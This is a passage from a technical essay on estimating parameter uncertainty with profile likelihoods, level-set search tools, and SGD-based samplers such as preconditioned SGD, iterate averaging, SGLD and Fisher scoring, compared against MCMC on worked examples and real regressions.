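That last number equals the spread of SGD at the KL-optimal step size because both depend on the average curvature, λ̄ = 0.52. When the model is well specified, SGD at this step size spreads equally in all directions with variance 1/(N·λ̄), so rotating the axes doesn't change its spread. In the new coordinates both diagonal entries of the Hessian equal λ̄, so the conditional variance is also 1/(N·λ̄). The other step-size rule, minimising KL(p‖q), gave 0.036, which is the marginal width in these coordinates. So when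 parameters are strongly correlated, the usual tuning of SGD tends to understate their uncertainty for much the same reason that slicing does.

### Contours that are not ellipses

The full extent makes sense for a posterior of any shape. If we fix θᵢ and minimise the loss over all the other parameters, the drop in the log posterior at that minimum, as a function of θᵢ, is a *profile*. Using the likelihood instead of the posterior gives the profile likelihood. A value of θᵢ lies within the full extent of the level set exactly when its profile drop is at most c, because then at least one setting of the other parameters puts the point inside the set.

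Physicists have computed uncertainties this way for decades. In *MINUIT*, the manual for a CERN fitting program, James (1998) describes a routine called MINOS that varies one parameter, re-minimises the function over all the others at each value, and finds the two points where the minimised function has risen by a chosen amount. For a negative log-likelihood, a rise of 0.5 gives one standard deviation. The routine needs a good minimum to start from, and James warns that it can take a lot of computation when there are many free parameters and the problem is far from linear. *Errors by MINOS* explains that the routine follows the function out to the threshold, so it doesn't have to assume that the curvature stays the same as at the minimum.

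In the first section's example of a commuter whose bus was late on 7 of 10 mornings, the level set for c = ½ runs from 0.545 to 0.829, which is 0.155 below the peak and 0.129 above it. The Laplace approximation misses this asymmetry, giving 0.145 on both sides. Half the length of the level set is 0.142, which is 8% more than the true standard deviation and only slightly closer to it than the Laplace value. The formula Vᵢᵢ = hᵢ²/(2c) is therefore only an approximation when the posterior isn't Gaussian, and different values of c give different answers. With several parameters, the estimate can also be wrong because a profile uses the best setting of the other parameters, while the marginal variance averages over all their possible settings.

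Likelihood contours also have a frequentist interpretation. A likelihood-ratio test rejects a parameter value if twice its drop in log-likelihood from the maximum exceeds a chi-squared threshold. The values it does not reject form a confidence region, which is a level set with the same c as in the table. Raubertas (2026), in *levelSets Example*, notes that replacing the likelihood with the posterior density makes the level set a Bayesian credible region. The two regions are identical if the prior is flat and the log-likelihood is quadratic, though the confidence level is how often such regions would contain the true parameters over repeated data sets, while the credible level is the probability that the parameters lie in this region given the observed data.

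### Two tools that search for contours

In *Dents the Likelihood Surface to Estimate Parameter Uncertainty*, O'Meara and Boyko describe dentist, an R package that searches for the contour with a random walk. The package reflects every log-likelihood above the threshold to the same distance below it, which turns the peak into a crater with the contour as its rim. A walk that favours higher values then stays near the rim.

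In the source file *R/dentist.R*, the default threshold is the chi-squared value for a joint 95% region. The walk accepts every uphill move on the dented surface, and accepts a downhill move of size d with probability 1 − d, or never if d exceeds 1. A Metropolis sampler would use e^(−d). The substitution does little harm because the package needs only the range of the points inside the region, not their density. Every 100 steps, the package lengthens the proposed moves if it has accepted more than 30% of them and shortens them if it has accepted fewer than 10%. If the largest or smallest value tried for a parameter is still inside the region, it widens the search for that parameter. The default lower bound for every parameter is zero, which suits rates but would cut off the negative values of any parameter that can have them.

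The documentation explains the purpose with a ridge, the most extreme case of the slice problem. If the data determine only that x + y = 5 and the optimiser returns (3, 2), then varying y with x held at 3 makes y look precisely known, although infinitely many pairs fit equally well.

The example in *dentist*, the package's introduction, uses 100 draws from a lognormal distribution, and its parameters are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. In a walk of 1,000 steps, 318 points fell inside the region, and their values for the mean ranged from 0.193 to 1.614. Dividing half that range by 2.45 gives a standard deviation of 0.290 for the mean, close to the usual standard error of 0.292. For the standard deviation of the logarithm, the region extended 0.43 below the best fit and 0.58 above it, an asymmetry that a Hessian cannot capture.

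On the exact contour for this model, the mean ranges from 0.179 to 1.628, so the walk stopped about 2% short. It was 12% short after its first 250 steps. Because all its points lie inside the region, the walk can only underestimate how far the region extends. Each step also evaluates the likelihood on the full data set, as a Metropolis proposal does.

O'Meara designed the tool for evolutionary biology, where many programs return a best fit without error bars. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, applied it to a three-parameter model that splits apparent rates of evolution into a constant, a trend and an artefact of measurement error. For one body-size data set, they report a constant rate of 0.059 with an interval of 0.051 to 0.069. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.0046 if c was 1.92, or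 about 0.0032 if c was 3.91, the value for a joint region for three parameters.

The package levelSets, by Richard Raubertas, searches along straight rays instead, an idea from Kim and Lindsay (2011). *levelSets Problem Setup* (2026) describes the search. The program evaluates the function at several positions along each ray, finds a neighbouring pair with one point inside the level set and one outside, and repeatedly halves the gap between them until it locates the boundary. It can also choose new starting points for the rays, to reach parts of the boundary that earlier rays missed. If the level set is much longer in one direction, the user should rescale the parameters first, or the rays will cover that direction poorly.

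Rays can work for awkward shapes, but the line segments they produce need checking. *Introduction to the levelSets Package* uses a function with two separate hills. The first 50 rays produced 67 line segments that appeared to lie inside the level set, but a further check showed that 8 of them crossed the gap between the hills.

Raubertas's main statistical example shows how much a real contour can differ from an ellipse. Of 4,156 integrated circuits tested for 1,370 hours, 28 failed. The model has three parameters: the fraction of defective circuits, and the shape and scale of the distribution of their failure times. A Gaussian approximation would make the 95% region extend 2.80 standard errors in each direction. The actual region is egg-shaped, is not centred on the best fit, and extends beyond three standard errors, especially towards large values of the scale, because with so few failures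 the data hardly limit how long the remaining defective circuits might last. A set of 81 adaptive rays outlined the region more clearly than 100 rays from a single point.

The examples that come with Raubertas's package have two to five dimensions, and random search gets harder beyond that. Even if the user rescales a problem with 100 parameters so that the contour is a perfect sphere, a random ray typically has only about a tenth of its length along any given parameter. The best of 1,000 rays gets only about a third of the way to the extreme point, so a variance computed from it would be about nine times too small. MINOS avoids this by searching for the extreme point directly, but it needs a series of optimisations for every parameter.

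### The average drop sets the step size

In many dimensions, nearly all of the posterior's probability lies where its density is far below the peak. Each dimension adds ½ to the average drop in log density, so with D parameters the drop averages D/2 across draws from the posterior, with a standard deviation of √(D/2). For 100 parameters, that is 50 ± 7.

SGD's average drop is ½N·Tr(AΣ), which by the trace formula of Mandt and colleagues equals

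N·ε·Tr(C) / (4S).

This equals D/2 exactly when ε is ε*, the step size that minimises KL(q‖p), so SGD with that step size is at the posterior's average height.

This suggests a way to tune SGD without estimating the gradient noise. One can run SGD at a small step size ε, compute the full-data loss at a sample of iterates, and compare their average drop with D/2. The drop is proportional to ε, so one correction is enough. In the running example, a trial run at ε = 0.1 has an average drop of 2.6, compared with 1 for the posterior, and dividing 0.1 by 2.6 gives ε* = 0.038. The method needs an accurate value for the minimum loss, because any error in that value is multiplied by N when computing the drop.

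For the demonstration in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, the same formula gives an average drop of 1.5 instead of 1, so the iterates are about 50% too far down.

SGD's iterates can be at the right height on average and still be wrongly distributed around the contour. At ε* in the running example, θ₁ accounts for 96% of SGD's average drop and θ₂ for 4%, whereas under the posterior each accounts for half. Along θ₂, the edge of the c = ½ level set is 0.05 from the centre, or 3.6 SGD standard deviations. About 0.03% of the iterates lie beyond that distance, compared with 32% of posterior draws. Along θ₁ the iterates are too spread out, with 47% of them more than 0.01 from the centre, compared with 32% of posterior draws.

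The standard deviation of the drops can be used to check the shape of the iterates' covariance, Σ. Suppose the iterates are Gaussian around the minimum, and let m₁ to m_D be the eigenvalues of N·A^½ΣA^½, which are all 1 when Σ equals the posterior covariance. The drops have mean ½Σmᵢ and variance ½Σmᵢ². If both equal D/2, then Σ(mᵢ − 1)² = D − 2D + D = 0, so every eigenvalue is 1 and Σ equals the posterior covariance. In the running example, SGD gives the correct mean but a standard deviation of 1.36 instead of 1. The check is weak in high dimensions. A single direction in which the iterates hardly move lowers the variance by at most ½, against a total of 50 when D = 100, so detecting it would take a great many independent iterates.

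### Fitting a quadratic to the path

The iterates rarely reach the edge of the c = ½ level set along θ₂, so their range inside the set is a poor estimate of its extent. A smaller c helps because the contour is closer in. For c = 0.1 it ends at θ₂ = 0.022, only 1.6 SGD standard deviations out. But an iterate near that endpoint must also have θ₁ near zero, and few iterates do.

It is more efficient to use all the recorded points at once. Take the parameter values from a number of iterates, compute the full-data loss at each, and fit

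L(θ) ≈ a + bᵀθ + ½θᵀAθ

by least squares. The fitted A gives the posterior covariance A⁻¹/N, and from it the extent of any level set. How the iterates are distributed no longer matters, as long as they vary in every direction.

The drop is 0.98 at the point (0.014, 0) and 0.0392 at (0, 0.014). Dividing each by 0.014² gives coefficients of 5,000 and 200, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.01 for θ₁ and 0.05 for θ₂. The width for θ₂ is correct even though the point used to find it is less than a third of a standard deviation from the center. Real iterates don't lie on the axes, so the fit has to determine six coefficients: one constant, two slopes, two curvatures and a cross term. Six full-data losses are enough if the loss is exactly quadratic, and additional points test whether it is.

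No paper or forum post seems to propose computing level-set variances from an optimiser's path. The closest work is probably *Early Stopping as Nonparametric Variational Inference*, by Duvenaud, Maclaurin and Adams. They draw SGD's starting point at random from an initial distribution and treat the distribution after some number of steps as an approximate posterior. By tracking how its entropy, a measure of spread, changes at each step, they estimate a lower bound on the probability of the data under the model. The bound helps choose settings such as when to stop training, but it doesn't use contours or give each parameter's variance.

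The quadratic fit needs full-data losses, because the losses that SGD computes along the way are far too noisy. If the example is a regression with residual variance 1, the loss on a minibatch of 100 has a standard error of about 0.07. Multiplying by N gives an error of about 700 in a drop that averages 1. Evaluating the iterate and the minimum on the same minibatch cancels most of the error but still leaves about 14.

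The fit also assumes that the loss stays quadratic well beyond the points it uses. The iterates typically reach 0.014 along θ₂, and the fit extrapolates from there to 0.05. MINOS and dentist measure the loss at the contour itself, but a quadratic fit, like the Laplace approximation, misses any departure from quadratic shape farther out. The variance estimate is least reliable in flat directions. Along θ₂ the average contribution to the drop is only 0.04, so a small cubic term or numerical error can change the estimate greatly, and in a singular model some directions have no curvature to fit.

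With D parameters there are (D+1)(D+2)/2 coefficients, which is 6 for two parameters, 66 for ten and 5,151 for a hundred. Each coefficient requires at least one more evaluation of the loss on the full data set. Recording full-data gradients instead reduces the count to D + 1, or 101 evaluations for a hundred parameters, because each gradient contains D numbers. The procedure then amounts to computing the Hessian by finite differences, and it needs the same D² memory.

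Dropping the cross terms from the quadratic fit leaves 2D + 1 coefficients, or 201 for a hundred parameters. But if the iterates spread equally in all directions, this fit recovers only the diagonal entries Aᵢᵢ. Their inverses are the conditional variances, so the error bars are again those of a slice through the posterior with the other parameters held fixed. For two parameters with a correlation of 0.9, these error bars are 56% too narrow.

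## How can the iterates be made to match the posterior's shape?

A quadratic fit leaves SGD unchanged and computes the posterior from recorded losses. We can instead change SGD so that its output has the posterior's covariance, by giving each direction its own step size, averaging the iterates over time, or adding noise to each step. In the running example, a good correction should change SGD's standard deviations from 0.0139 for both parameters to the correct 0.01 and 0.05, without taking too many passes over the data.

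### A step size for each direction

A *preconditioner* is a matrix H that replaces the single step size:

θ ← θ − H·ĝ(θ)

The argument behind the covariance equation for plain SGD now gives

HAΣ + ΣAH = (1/S)·HCH.

Mandt and colleagues minimise KL(q‖p) over H, as they did over ε, and find

H* = (2S/N)·C⁻¹.

If we substitute this and Σ = A⁻¹/N, both sides equal (4S/N²)·C⁻¹. **Under the four assumptions, the iterates therefore have exactly the posterior's covariance.** The calculation does not require C = A, so this result also holds for a wrong model.

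In the running example, C⁻¹ has diagonal entries 1 and 25, so the step is 0.02 along θ₁ and 0.5 along θ₂. This combines the two step sizes that each matched one parameter in plain SGD. Because the steps are finite, both variances are too large by a factor of 1/(1 − S/N), an excess of 1% for minibatches of 100 and 11% for minibatches of 1,000.

Preconditioning also speeds up sampling. A displacement in either parameter now shrinks by a factor of e in 50 steps, or half a pass, whereas the same reduction in θ₂ took 6.5 passes before. On a logistic regression with a million airline records, Negrea and colleagues found that plain SGD took about 150 passes per independent draw and preconditioned SGD about one.

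The algorithm has to learn C as it runs. Mandt and colleagues use a running average,

Cₜ = (1 − κₜ)·Cₜ₋₁ + κₜ·(ĝ₁ − ĝ_S)(ĝ₁ − ĝ_S)ᵀ,

where ĝ₁ is the gradient of the first example in the minibatch, ĝ_S is the minibatch average, and the weight κₜ shrinks like 1/t. Because the minibatch includes the first example, the estimate is too low by a factor of 1 − 1/S, which is negligible unless S is small. The bigger problem is the size of the matrix. It has as many entries as the Hessian, and it has no inverse until at least D steps have contributed to it. Multiplying by the inverse then adds about D² operations to every step. Mandt and colleagues consider this impractical for many real problems.

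Full preconditioning is also somewhat circular when the model is well specified. C is then close to A, so C⁻¹/N already approximates the posterior covariance and sampling adds little. *Statistical inference using SGD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) notes in a footnote that either matrix can be used in this case. Full preconditioning is more useful when C and A differ, because A⁻¹ can then be estimated from the iterates without computing second derivatives.

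The cheaper version keeps only the diagonal:

H_kk = 2S / (N·C_kk)

A diagonal preconditioner takes D numbers instead of D². It is exact in the running example, where C is diagonal, but it corrects only for differences in scale between parameters, not for correlations between them. In the rotated coordinates φ₁ and φ₂ from the previous section, both diagonal entries of C are 0.52, so both steps are 0.038 and the method reduces to plain SGD. The standard deviations are again 0.0139, but the correct marginal value is 0.036.

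Optimisers such as AdaGrad and RMSProp divide by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which gives only part of the diagonal correction. Mandt and colleagues derive the best overall step size for this case, 2DS/(N·Tr(CG⁻¹)), where G is the diagonal matrix of the square roots of C_kk. In the running example, it gives steps of 0.033 and 0.167, and standard deviations of 0.0129 and 0.0289. The KL divergence falls from 0.96 to 0.29, a useful improvement for very little work, but the standard deviation of θ₂ is still 42% too small.

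### Averaging the iterates over a pass

Suppose SGD has already reached its stationary distribution and runs for T more steps. Write eₜ for the gradient error at step t, so that each step is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ε(Aθₜ + eₜ). Adding up the T steps and solving for the average iterate θ̄ gives

θ̄ = −A⁻¹ē − A⁻¹(θ_T − θ₀)/(εT),

where ē is the average error. If T = N/S, the steps use N randomly drawn examples, or one pass, and ē has covariance C/N. When the last term is small, θ̄ therefore has covariance A⁻¹CA⁻¹/N. For a well-specified model this equals A⁻¹/N, the posterior covariance. The step size has dropped out, and no one had to estimate or invert a matrix. Li and colleagues give essentially this argument in continuous time.

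Mandt and colleagues turn it into a sampler, *iterate averaging stochastic gradient* (IASG). It runs SGD to stationarity, averages the next N/S iterates, records the average as one draw, and starts a new average. They also work out the effect of the last term. In a direction with curvature λ, the variance of the average is

(1/(Nλ)) · [1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x], with x = εNλ/S.

The factor outside the brackets is the posterior variance, and x is the length of the pass measured in relaxation times. If x is large, SGD forgets its starting point many times during a pass and the bracket is close to 1. If x is small, the iterates hardly move during the pass and averaging accomplishes little. (Their separate formula for the largest error has S/ε in the exponent where the derivation gives ε/S.)

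With ε = 1 in the running example, x is 100 along θ₁ and 4 along θ₂. The bracket for θ₂ is 0.755, so its standard deviation is 0.043 instead of 0.05. Here are some other settings:

| ε | S | Passes per average | Standard deviation, θ₁ | Standard deviation, θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | – | – | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |
| 0.038 | 100 | 1 | 0.0086 | 0.0135 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0434 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0474 |
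| 1 | 100 | 8, rescaled | 0.0100 | 0.0492 |

The method in the last row averages over eight passes and multiplies the deviations from the centre by √8. It is accurate but uses eight times as much data per draw. These values come from the continuous-time formula, which may be inaccurate at ε = 1, but an exact calculation for discrete steps at that ε gives 0.0100 and 0.0436.

So averaging needs far larger steps than those that make plain SGD resemble the posterior. At ε = 1, the individual iterates have a standard deviation of 0.1 along θ₁, ten times the posterior's. The loss has to be quadratic over this wider region, not just where the posterior is concentrated. This requirement makes no difference in the running example but could matter a great deal in a model with a curved or skewed posterior.

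Stability also limits the step to 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature. Mandt and colleagues combine this limit with the need for a large x in the flattest direction and find that the method works only if (S/N)·(λ_max/λ_min) is small. If the curvatures are too unequal for that, they suggest a preconditioner close to A⁻¹, which changes how quickly the last term vanishes but not the limiting covariance.

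According to Negrea and colleagues, the claim that averaging can give one posterior draw per pass is erroneous because the correction is not small after a single pass. In their limit, ε/S shrinks like 1/N, which keeps the spread of the individual iterates proportional to the posterior's. As a result, neither x nor the correction changes with the amount of data. For preconditioned SGD that matches the posterior in a well-specified model, x is 2 in every direction, and a one-pass average has only 57% of the posterior variance. In their simulation, an average over one pass did not match the predicted covariance, while an average over eight passes came close.

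This is a real limitation, but Mandt and colleagues' formula also includes the correction, and they say how large ε/S must be to make it negligible. If ε and S stay fixed while N grows, x grows too and the correction vanishes. The two papers give the same variance for given N, S and ε. They differ on whether a step large enough to satisfy the condition is reasonable, which depends on how far from the minimum the loss remains quadratic.

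### Can a sampler beat one draw per pass?

Mandt and colleagues argue that averaging SGD's iterates is, at its best, as efficient as any sampler that uses only noisy gradients, because **no such sampler can produce more than one independent posterior draw per pass through the data**. Suppose a sampler needed only d gradient evaluations per independent draw, with d well below the N evaluations in a full pass. Averaging M of its draws would estimate the best-fitting parameters with covariance A⁻¹/(NM), using dM evaluations. Averaged SGD needs M passes, or NM evaluations, to reach the same covariance, so the sampler would find the optimum with less computation. But Polyak and Juditsky proved in 1992 that no algorithm with access only to noisy gradients can asymptotically outperform averaged SGD.

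The argument relies on the four assumptions about SGD, a data set large enough for the posterior to be Gaussian, and a well-specified model. Mandt and colleagues call these assumptions optimistic and see little reason to think that problems violating them would be easier. The most important assumption is that the sampler treats gradient noise as a black box and doesn't use the fact that the noise comes from a finite data set whose examples the sampler can revisit.

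Even with this limit there is a lot to gain, because HMC takes about five passes per nearly independent draw in the running example, and usually more on harder posteriors. But the computation per draw still grows in proportion to N, and estimating a full covariance matrix takes at least D draws, each requiring on the order of N·D operations. The total, about ND², is comparable to computing and inverting the Hessian directly, as long as N is larger than D. Mandt and colleagues suggest that averaging might do better when one needs only the few widest directions of the posterior.

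### When the model is wrong

If C and A differ, averaging gives A⁻¹CA⁻¹/N instead of the posterior covariance. Statisticians call this the *sandwich* covariance because C sits between two copies of A⁻¹.

This matrix describes how the best fit would vary if we could collect the data again. *Propagation of Error to the Rescue* (2023), on the website Notebooks, gives a short derivation. Let θ* be the best fit to unlimited data. In a sample of N points, the gradient of the loss at θ* is not quite zero, and its covariance is C/N. The sample's loss has its minimum where the curvature cancels this gradient, at a point displaced from θ* by about −A⁻¹ times the gradient. The covariance of that displacement is the sandwich. A pass of SGD with randomly drawn examples has much the same effect, with the resampled examples serving as a new data set.

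In the earlier example, a wrong model of the noise changed the first diagonal entry of C from 1 to 3 and left the second at 0.04. Nothing changes for θ₂. For θ₁, the posterior standard deviation stays at 0.01, but the sandwich covariance gives 0.0173, so a 95% posterior interval would contain the best-fitting value in only about 74% of repeated data sets.

Whether this is an error depends on the goal. The posterior gives the probability of each parameter value assuming that one of them generated the data, and that assumption is false when the model is wrong. The sandwich doesn't rely on it, so it is the better choice for a confidence interval for the best-fitting value, and in this example 0.0173 seems the better number to report. But someone using SGD as a substitute for MCMC would get 73% more uncertainty about θ₁ than MCMC would have given.

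Negrea and colleagues show that preconditioning SGD with H = (2S/N)·C⁻¹ gives the iterates the posterior covariance, while H = (2S/N)·A⁻¹ gives them the sandwich covariance. Using the second preconditioner and adding some Gaussian noise makes the covariance a weighted sum of the two. With equal weights, it matches the covariance of the *bagged posterior*, an average of the posteriors from many resampled data sets, which is meant to be more robust to a wrong model.

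Several papers use SGD to estimate the sandwich for its own sake. Li and colleagues discard the early iterates, divide the rest into segments, and average the first t iterates of each segment, skipping the others to reduce correlation between segments. With ordinary minibatches, they then rescale the deviations by √(tS/N). Their proof requires t to grow faster than 1/ε but slower than 1/ε². They suspect that the upper limit is an artefact, and larger fixed steps did better in their experiments. The theorem doesn't apply directly to logistic regression, because that loss isn't curved strongly enough far from the minimum, so they minimise the square of the loss plus a constant instead.

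*Statistical Inference for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2016) offers two covariance estimators for averaged SGD that need only one pass. The plug-in estimator computes A and C separately and combines them. The batch-means estimator uses only the iterates, averaging them in batches and measuring how much the averages vary. *Online Covariance Matrix Estimation in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu, Chen and Wu, 2020) updates a similar estimate with each new observation and proves that it converges at a rate comparable to offline methods. *High Confidence Level Inference is Almost Free using Parallel Stochastic Optimization* (2024) lists a third approach alongside these, which builds intervals from *pivotal* statistics, whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown covariance.

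### Adding noise on purpose

Preconditioning and averaging both work with the minibatch noise as it comes. *Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, tries to drown it out with noise of the right kind:

θ ← θ − (ε/2)·N·ĝ(θ) + √ε·V

V is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, drawn afresh at every step. An SGLD step with a given ε has the same gradient term as an SGD step of size εN/2. With the full gradient and very small steps, the gradient term and the added noise balance so that the long-run distribution is exactly exp(−N·L). The added noise is equally strong in all directions, a condition for sampling a tempered posterior that plain SGD did not meet.

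Minibatch noise is still present, however, and at any fixed step size it makes the distribution too wide. To see by how much, take one direction with curvature a and single-example gradient variance c. A stationary variance v must satisfy

v = (1 − εNa/2)²·v + ε + ε²N²c/(4S).

The last two terms are the variance of the added noise and of the minibatch noise. For small steps the solution is

v ≈ 1/(Na) + εNc/(4Sa).

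The first term is the posterior variance and the second is the excess variance. In a well-specified model, c = a, so the excess variance is εN/(4S) in every direction.

Mandt and colleagues also find that SGLD overstates the posterior covariance, but the constant in their equation doesn't follow from their update. The equation implies an excess of ε/(2S), which is smaller than the excess derived above by a factor of N/2, or 5,000 in the running example. A step size chosen from it would make the distribution far too wide. The covariance formula in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, 2018) agrees with the derivation above.

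If we accept a variance that is 10% too large along θ₁, the excess can be as large as 0.00001, which requires ε = 4·10⁻⁷. The standard deviations are then accurate, at 0.0105 and 0.0501. But the equivalent SGD step is only 0.002, so a displacement along θ₂ takes 12,500 steps, or 125 passes, to shrink by a factor of e. At one draw per 125 passes, the 50 draws needed to estimate a standard deviation to within 10% take 6,250 passes, compared with about 250 for HMC.

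As with plain SGD, changing the minibatch size doesn't help. For any S and N, θ₂ takes 1/(2f·0.04) passes to relax, where f is the allowed fractional excess along θ₁. In *The True Cost of SGLD*, Nagapetyan and Duncan (2017) concluded more generally that reaching a target accuracy takes roughly the same computation at any minibatch size.

Many users set ε inversely proportional to N, which keeps the equivalent SGD step fixed. Brosse and colleagues show that SGLD then behaves more like SGD as the data set grows, because the posterior narrows but the spread from minibatch noise does not. In the running example, SGLD with an equivalent step of 0.1 gives standard deviations of 0.0245 and 0.0548. With a hundred times as much data, the posterior values fall to 0.001 and 0.005, but SGLD still gives 0.0224 and 0.0229. Plain SGD with the same step would give 0.0224 for both.

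Welling and Teh's own remedy was to shrink the step over time. As *Control Variates for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2017) explains, the noise from the gradient estimate then fades faster than the added noise, so the samples eventually come from approximately the right distribution. But smaller steps also slow the sampler down. Teh and Thiery (2014) proved in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* that the method converges and that the best schedule shrinks the step in proportion to m^(−1/3) after m steps. The sampling error then falls at the same rate, so halving it takes eight times as many steps, compared with four times as many for ordinary MCMC.

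### Removing the minibatch noise

A more effective remedy is to compute each minibatch gradient twice, at the current θ and at the best fit θ̂, and use the difference ĝ(θ) − ĝ(θ̂). The full gradient at θ̂ is zero, so the difference still gives the correct gradient on average. Most of the noise cancels because the same examples produce nearly the same error at both points. Statisticians call the subtracted term a *control variate*, and Brosse and colleagues call the resulting sampler SGLDFP, where FP stands for "fixed point".

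If the running example is a regression with Gaussian inputs and residual variance 1, the control variate reduces the variance of the gradient noise by a factor of about 3,000 within the posterior's width. With minibatches of 10, the equivalent SGD step can then be about 0.14, with a 10% excess along θ₁. At that step size, θ₂ relaxes in about 175 steps, which is less than a fifth of a pass through the data, compared with 125 passes for SGLD.

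This is faster than one draw per pass, but it doesn't contradict the bound, because a control variate exploits the finite data set instead of treating the noise as a black box. Brosse and colleagues prove that the number of gradient evaluations needed to reach an accuracy of order 1/√N doesn't grow with N, whereas for the full-gradient version it is proportional to N. Finding θ̂ accurately enough takes work proportional to N, but only once. The theory assumes a loss that curves upward everywhere and has a single minimum to use as the reference point, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

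Recent error analyses also identify gradient noise as the main obstacle. Lu, Ye and Zhou (2025), in *Mean Square Error Analysis of Stochastic Gradient and Variance-Reduced Sampling Algorithms*, study a relative of SGLD that gives the parameters a velocity, as HMC does, and uses a more accurate integrator. For convex problems they prove that the bias is still proportional to the step size, with a leading coefficient proportional to the variance of the gradient noise, so a better integrator alone doesn't fix the bias. If the sampler also reduces the noise by comparing with gradients at a periodically updated reference point, the bias falls with the square of the step size once the step is small enough. The threshold is proportional to S/N, so the step must be very small to get this improvement with small minibatches from a large data set.

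Lu and colleagues also list a 2025 result by Shaw and Whalley for a version of SGLD that goes through the data in reshuffled order instead of drawing each minibatch independently. The bound on this version's distance from the posterior is proportional to the step size, while the comparable bound for independent minibatches includes the square root of the step size. Reshuffling is already standard in neural network training and requires no extra computation.

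The sampler in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) limits the harm from gradient noise without changing the noise itself. It moves each parameter up or down by exactly √ε, and the minibatch gradient affects only the probability of each direction, so noise can't make the moves larger. A noisy gradient can still distort the covariances between moves of different parameters.

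In the running example, the gradient errors of the two parameters are uncorrelated, and this method gives both variances exactly, but it isn't much faster than SGLD. The probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 for gradient errors of up to three standard deviations, so ε can be at most 4.4·10⁻⁷. Relaxation along θ₂ then takes about 110 passes. In practice, Mensch and colleagues use larger steps and clip the probabilities, which can introduce a bias that they found harmless at the settings they tested.

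Another option is to bring back the acceptance test. *JaxSGMC* (Thaler, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024), a software library for stochastic-gradient MCMC, includes methods that accept or reject several consecutive moves together, so each group needs only one full-data evaluation. The library also offers SGLD with an RMSProp preconditioner, which is diagonal and therefore practical for large networks.

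### Adding only the noise that is missing

SGLD adds the same amount of noise in every direction, but it would be better to add less in directions where the minibatches already supply more. *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) derives a modified SGLD that removes the bias from gradient noise to first order in the step size. Stochastic gradient Fisher scoring (*Bayesian Posterior Sampling via Stochastic Gradient Fisher Scoring*, 2012) combines added noise with a preconditioner and can remove that bias entirely.

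With the step size absorbed into H, the update is

θ ← θ − H·ĝ(θ) + H·E·W,

where W is standard Gaussian noise and EEᵀ is the covariance of the noise added to the gradient. Mandt and colleagues show that the best preconditioner for a given E is

H* = (2/N)·(C/S + EEᵀ)⁻¹,

and that it gives the posterior covariance exactly, under the same assumptions as before. The bracket is simply the total noise from both sources. With E = 0 this is preconditioned SGD. If the added noise is very large and equal in all directions, H is nearly a multiple of the identity and the method approaches SGLD.

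The choice of E can prevent large steps. Preconditioned SGD takes its longest steps where the gradient noise is weakest, and underestimating C in such a direction can make it unstable. Mandt and colleagues suggest capping the step and adding just enough noise to compensate. The advice in the original paper was instead to make the added noise proportional to C.

In the running example, with a step size of 0.02 in both directions, the minibatch noise is already sufficient along θ₁. Along θ₂, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each update gives the correct width of 0.05. Relaxation takes 12.5 passes, compared with half a pass for preconditioned SGD and 125 for SGLD with its 10% excess.

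When parameters are correlated, Fisher scoring is also exact only with the full matrix C, but its users usually keep only the diagonal. In the rotated coordinates φ₁ and φ₂, the diagonal version with a step of 0.02 gives each parameter a standard deviation of 0.027, when the correct value is 0.036. A diagonal preconditioner without added noise gave 0.0139. Halving the Fisher scoring step to 0.01 and adding correspondingly more noise raises the estimate to 0.032, but relaxation then takes 25 passes.

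## How do the cheap estimates compare with MCMC on ordinary statistical models?

We know the correct standard deviations in advance in the running example, but on real data someone must first compute a reference posterior. The input variables in real data are also usually correlated, which diagonal corrections handle badly. The published comparisons cover a few regressions, a standard collection of about 50 Bayesian models, and some problems from cosmology.

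### Three regressions on real data

Mandt and colleagues used three public data sets: the 4,898 wines from their covariance test (11 features), 45,730 protein structures (8 features), and 245,057 colour samples, some of them human skin (3 features). They ran a linear regression on the first two and a logistic regression on the third, with minibatches of 100, 100 and 10,000. SGD had the KL-optimal step size, and SGLD had the largest step at which it stayed stable. They then fitted a Gaussian to each method's iterates and computed its KL divergence from the posterior:

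| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1,000.9 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| SGLD | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| Fisher scoring, diagonal | 12.8 | 0.864 | 597.4 |
| Fisher scoring, full | 0.8 | 0.005 | 1.3 |
| BBVI | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

BBVI is black-box variational inference, which adjusts a Gaussian by stochastic gradient steps to bring it as close as possible to the posterior.

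If the error on the wine data were the same in all 11 directions, a score of 0.7 would mean that the standard deviations were 26% too wide. A score of 2.9 would mean they were 55% too wide, and a score of 18.7 would mean they were one-ninth of the correct width.

Full preconditioning comes close to the posterior on all three data sets, as the theory predicts. Mandt and colleagues attribute the remaining gap on the wine data to the larger steps that a small data set requires. Diagonal preconditioning removes only a quarter of plain SGD's divergence on wine and a third on protein. The features already had equal length, so correlations probably cause most of the remaining divergence.

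On the skin data, the diagonal version did worse than plain SGD. An optimal diagonal preconditioner should do at least as well, because a single step size is a special case of a diagonal preconditioner. Either the formula H_kk = 2S/(N·C_kk) isn't optimal when features are correlated, or the four assumptions didn't hold.

Mandt and colleagues conclude that the approximation of the preconditioner matters more than the artificial noise. The scores only partly support this. SGLD had no preconditioner, yet on wine and protein it came far closer to the posterior than SGD with a diagonal one. But SGLD is slow, and the scores don't reflect how many passes each method needed.

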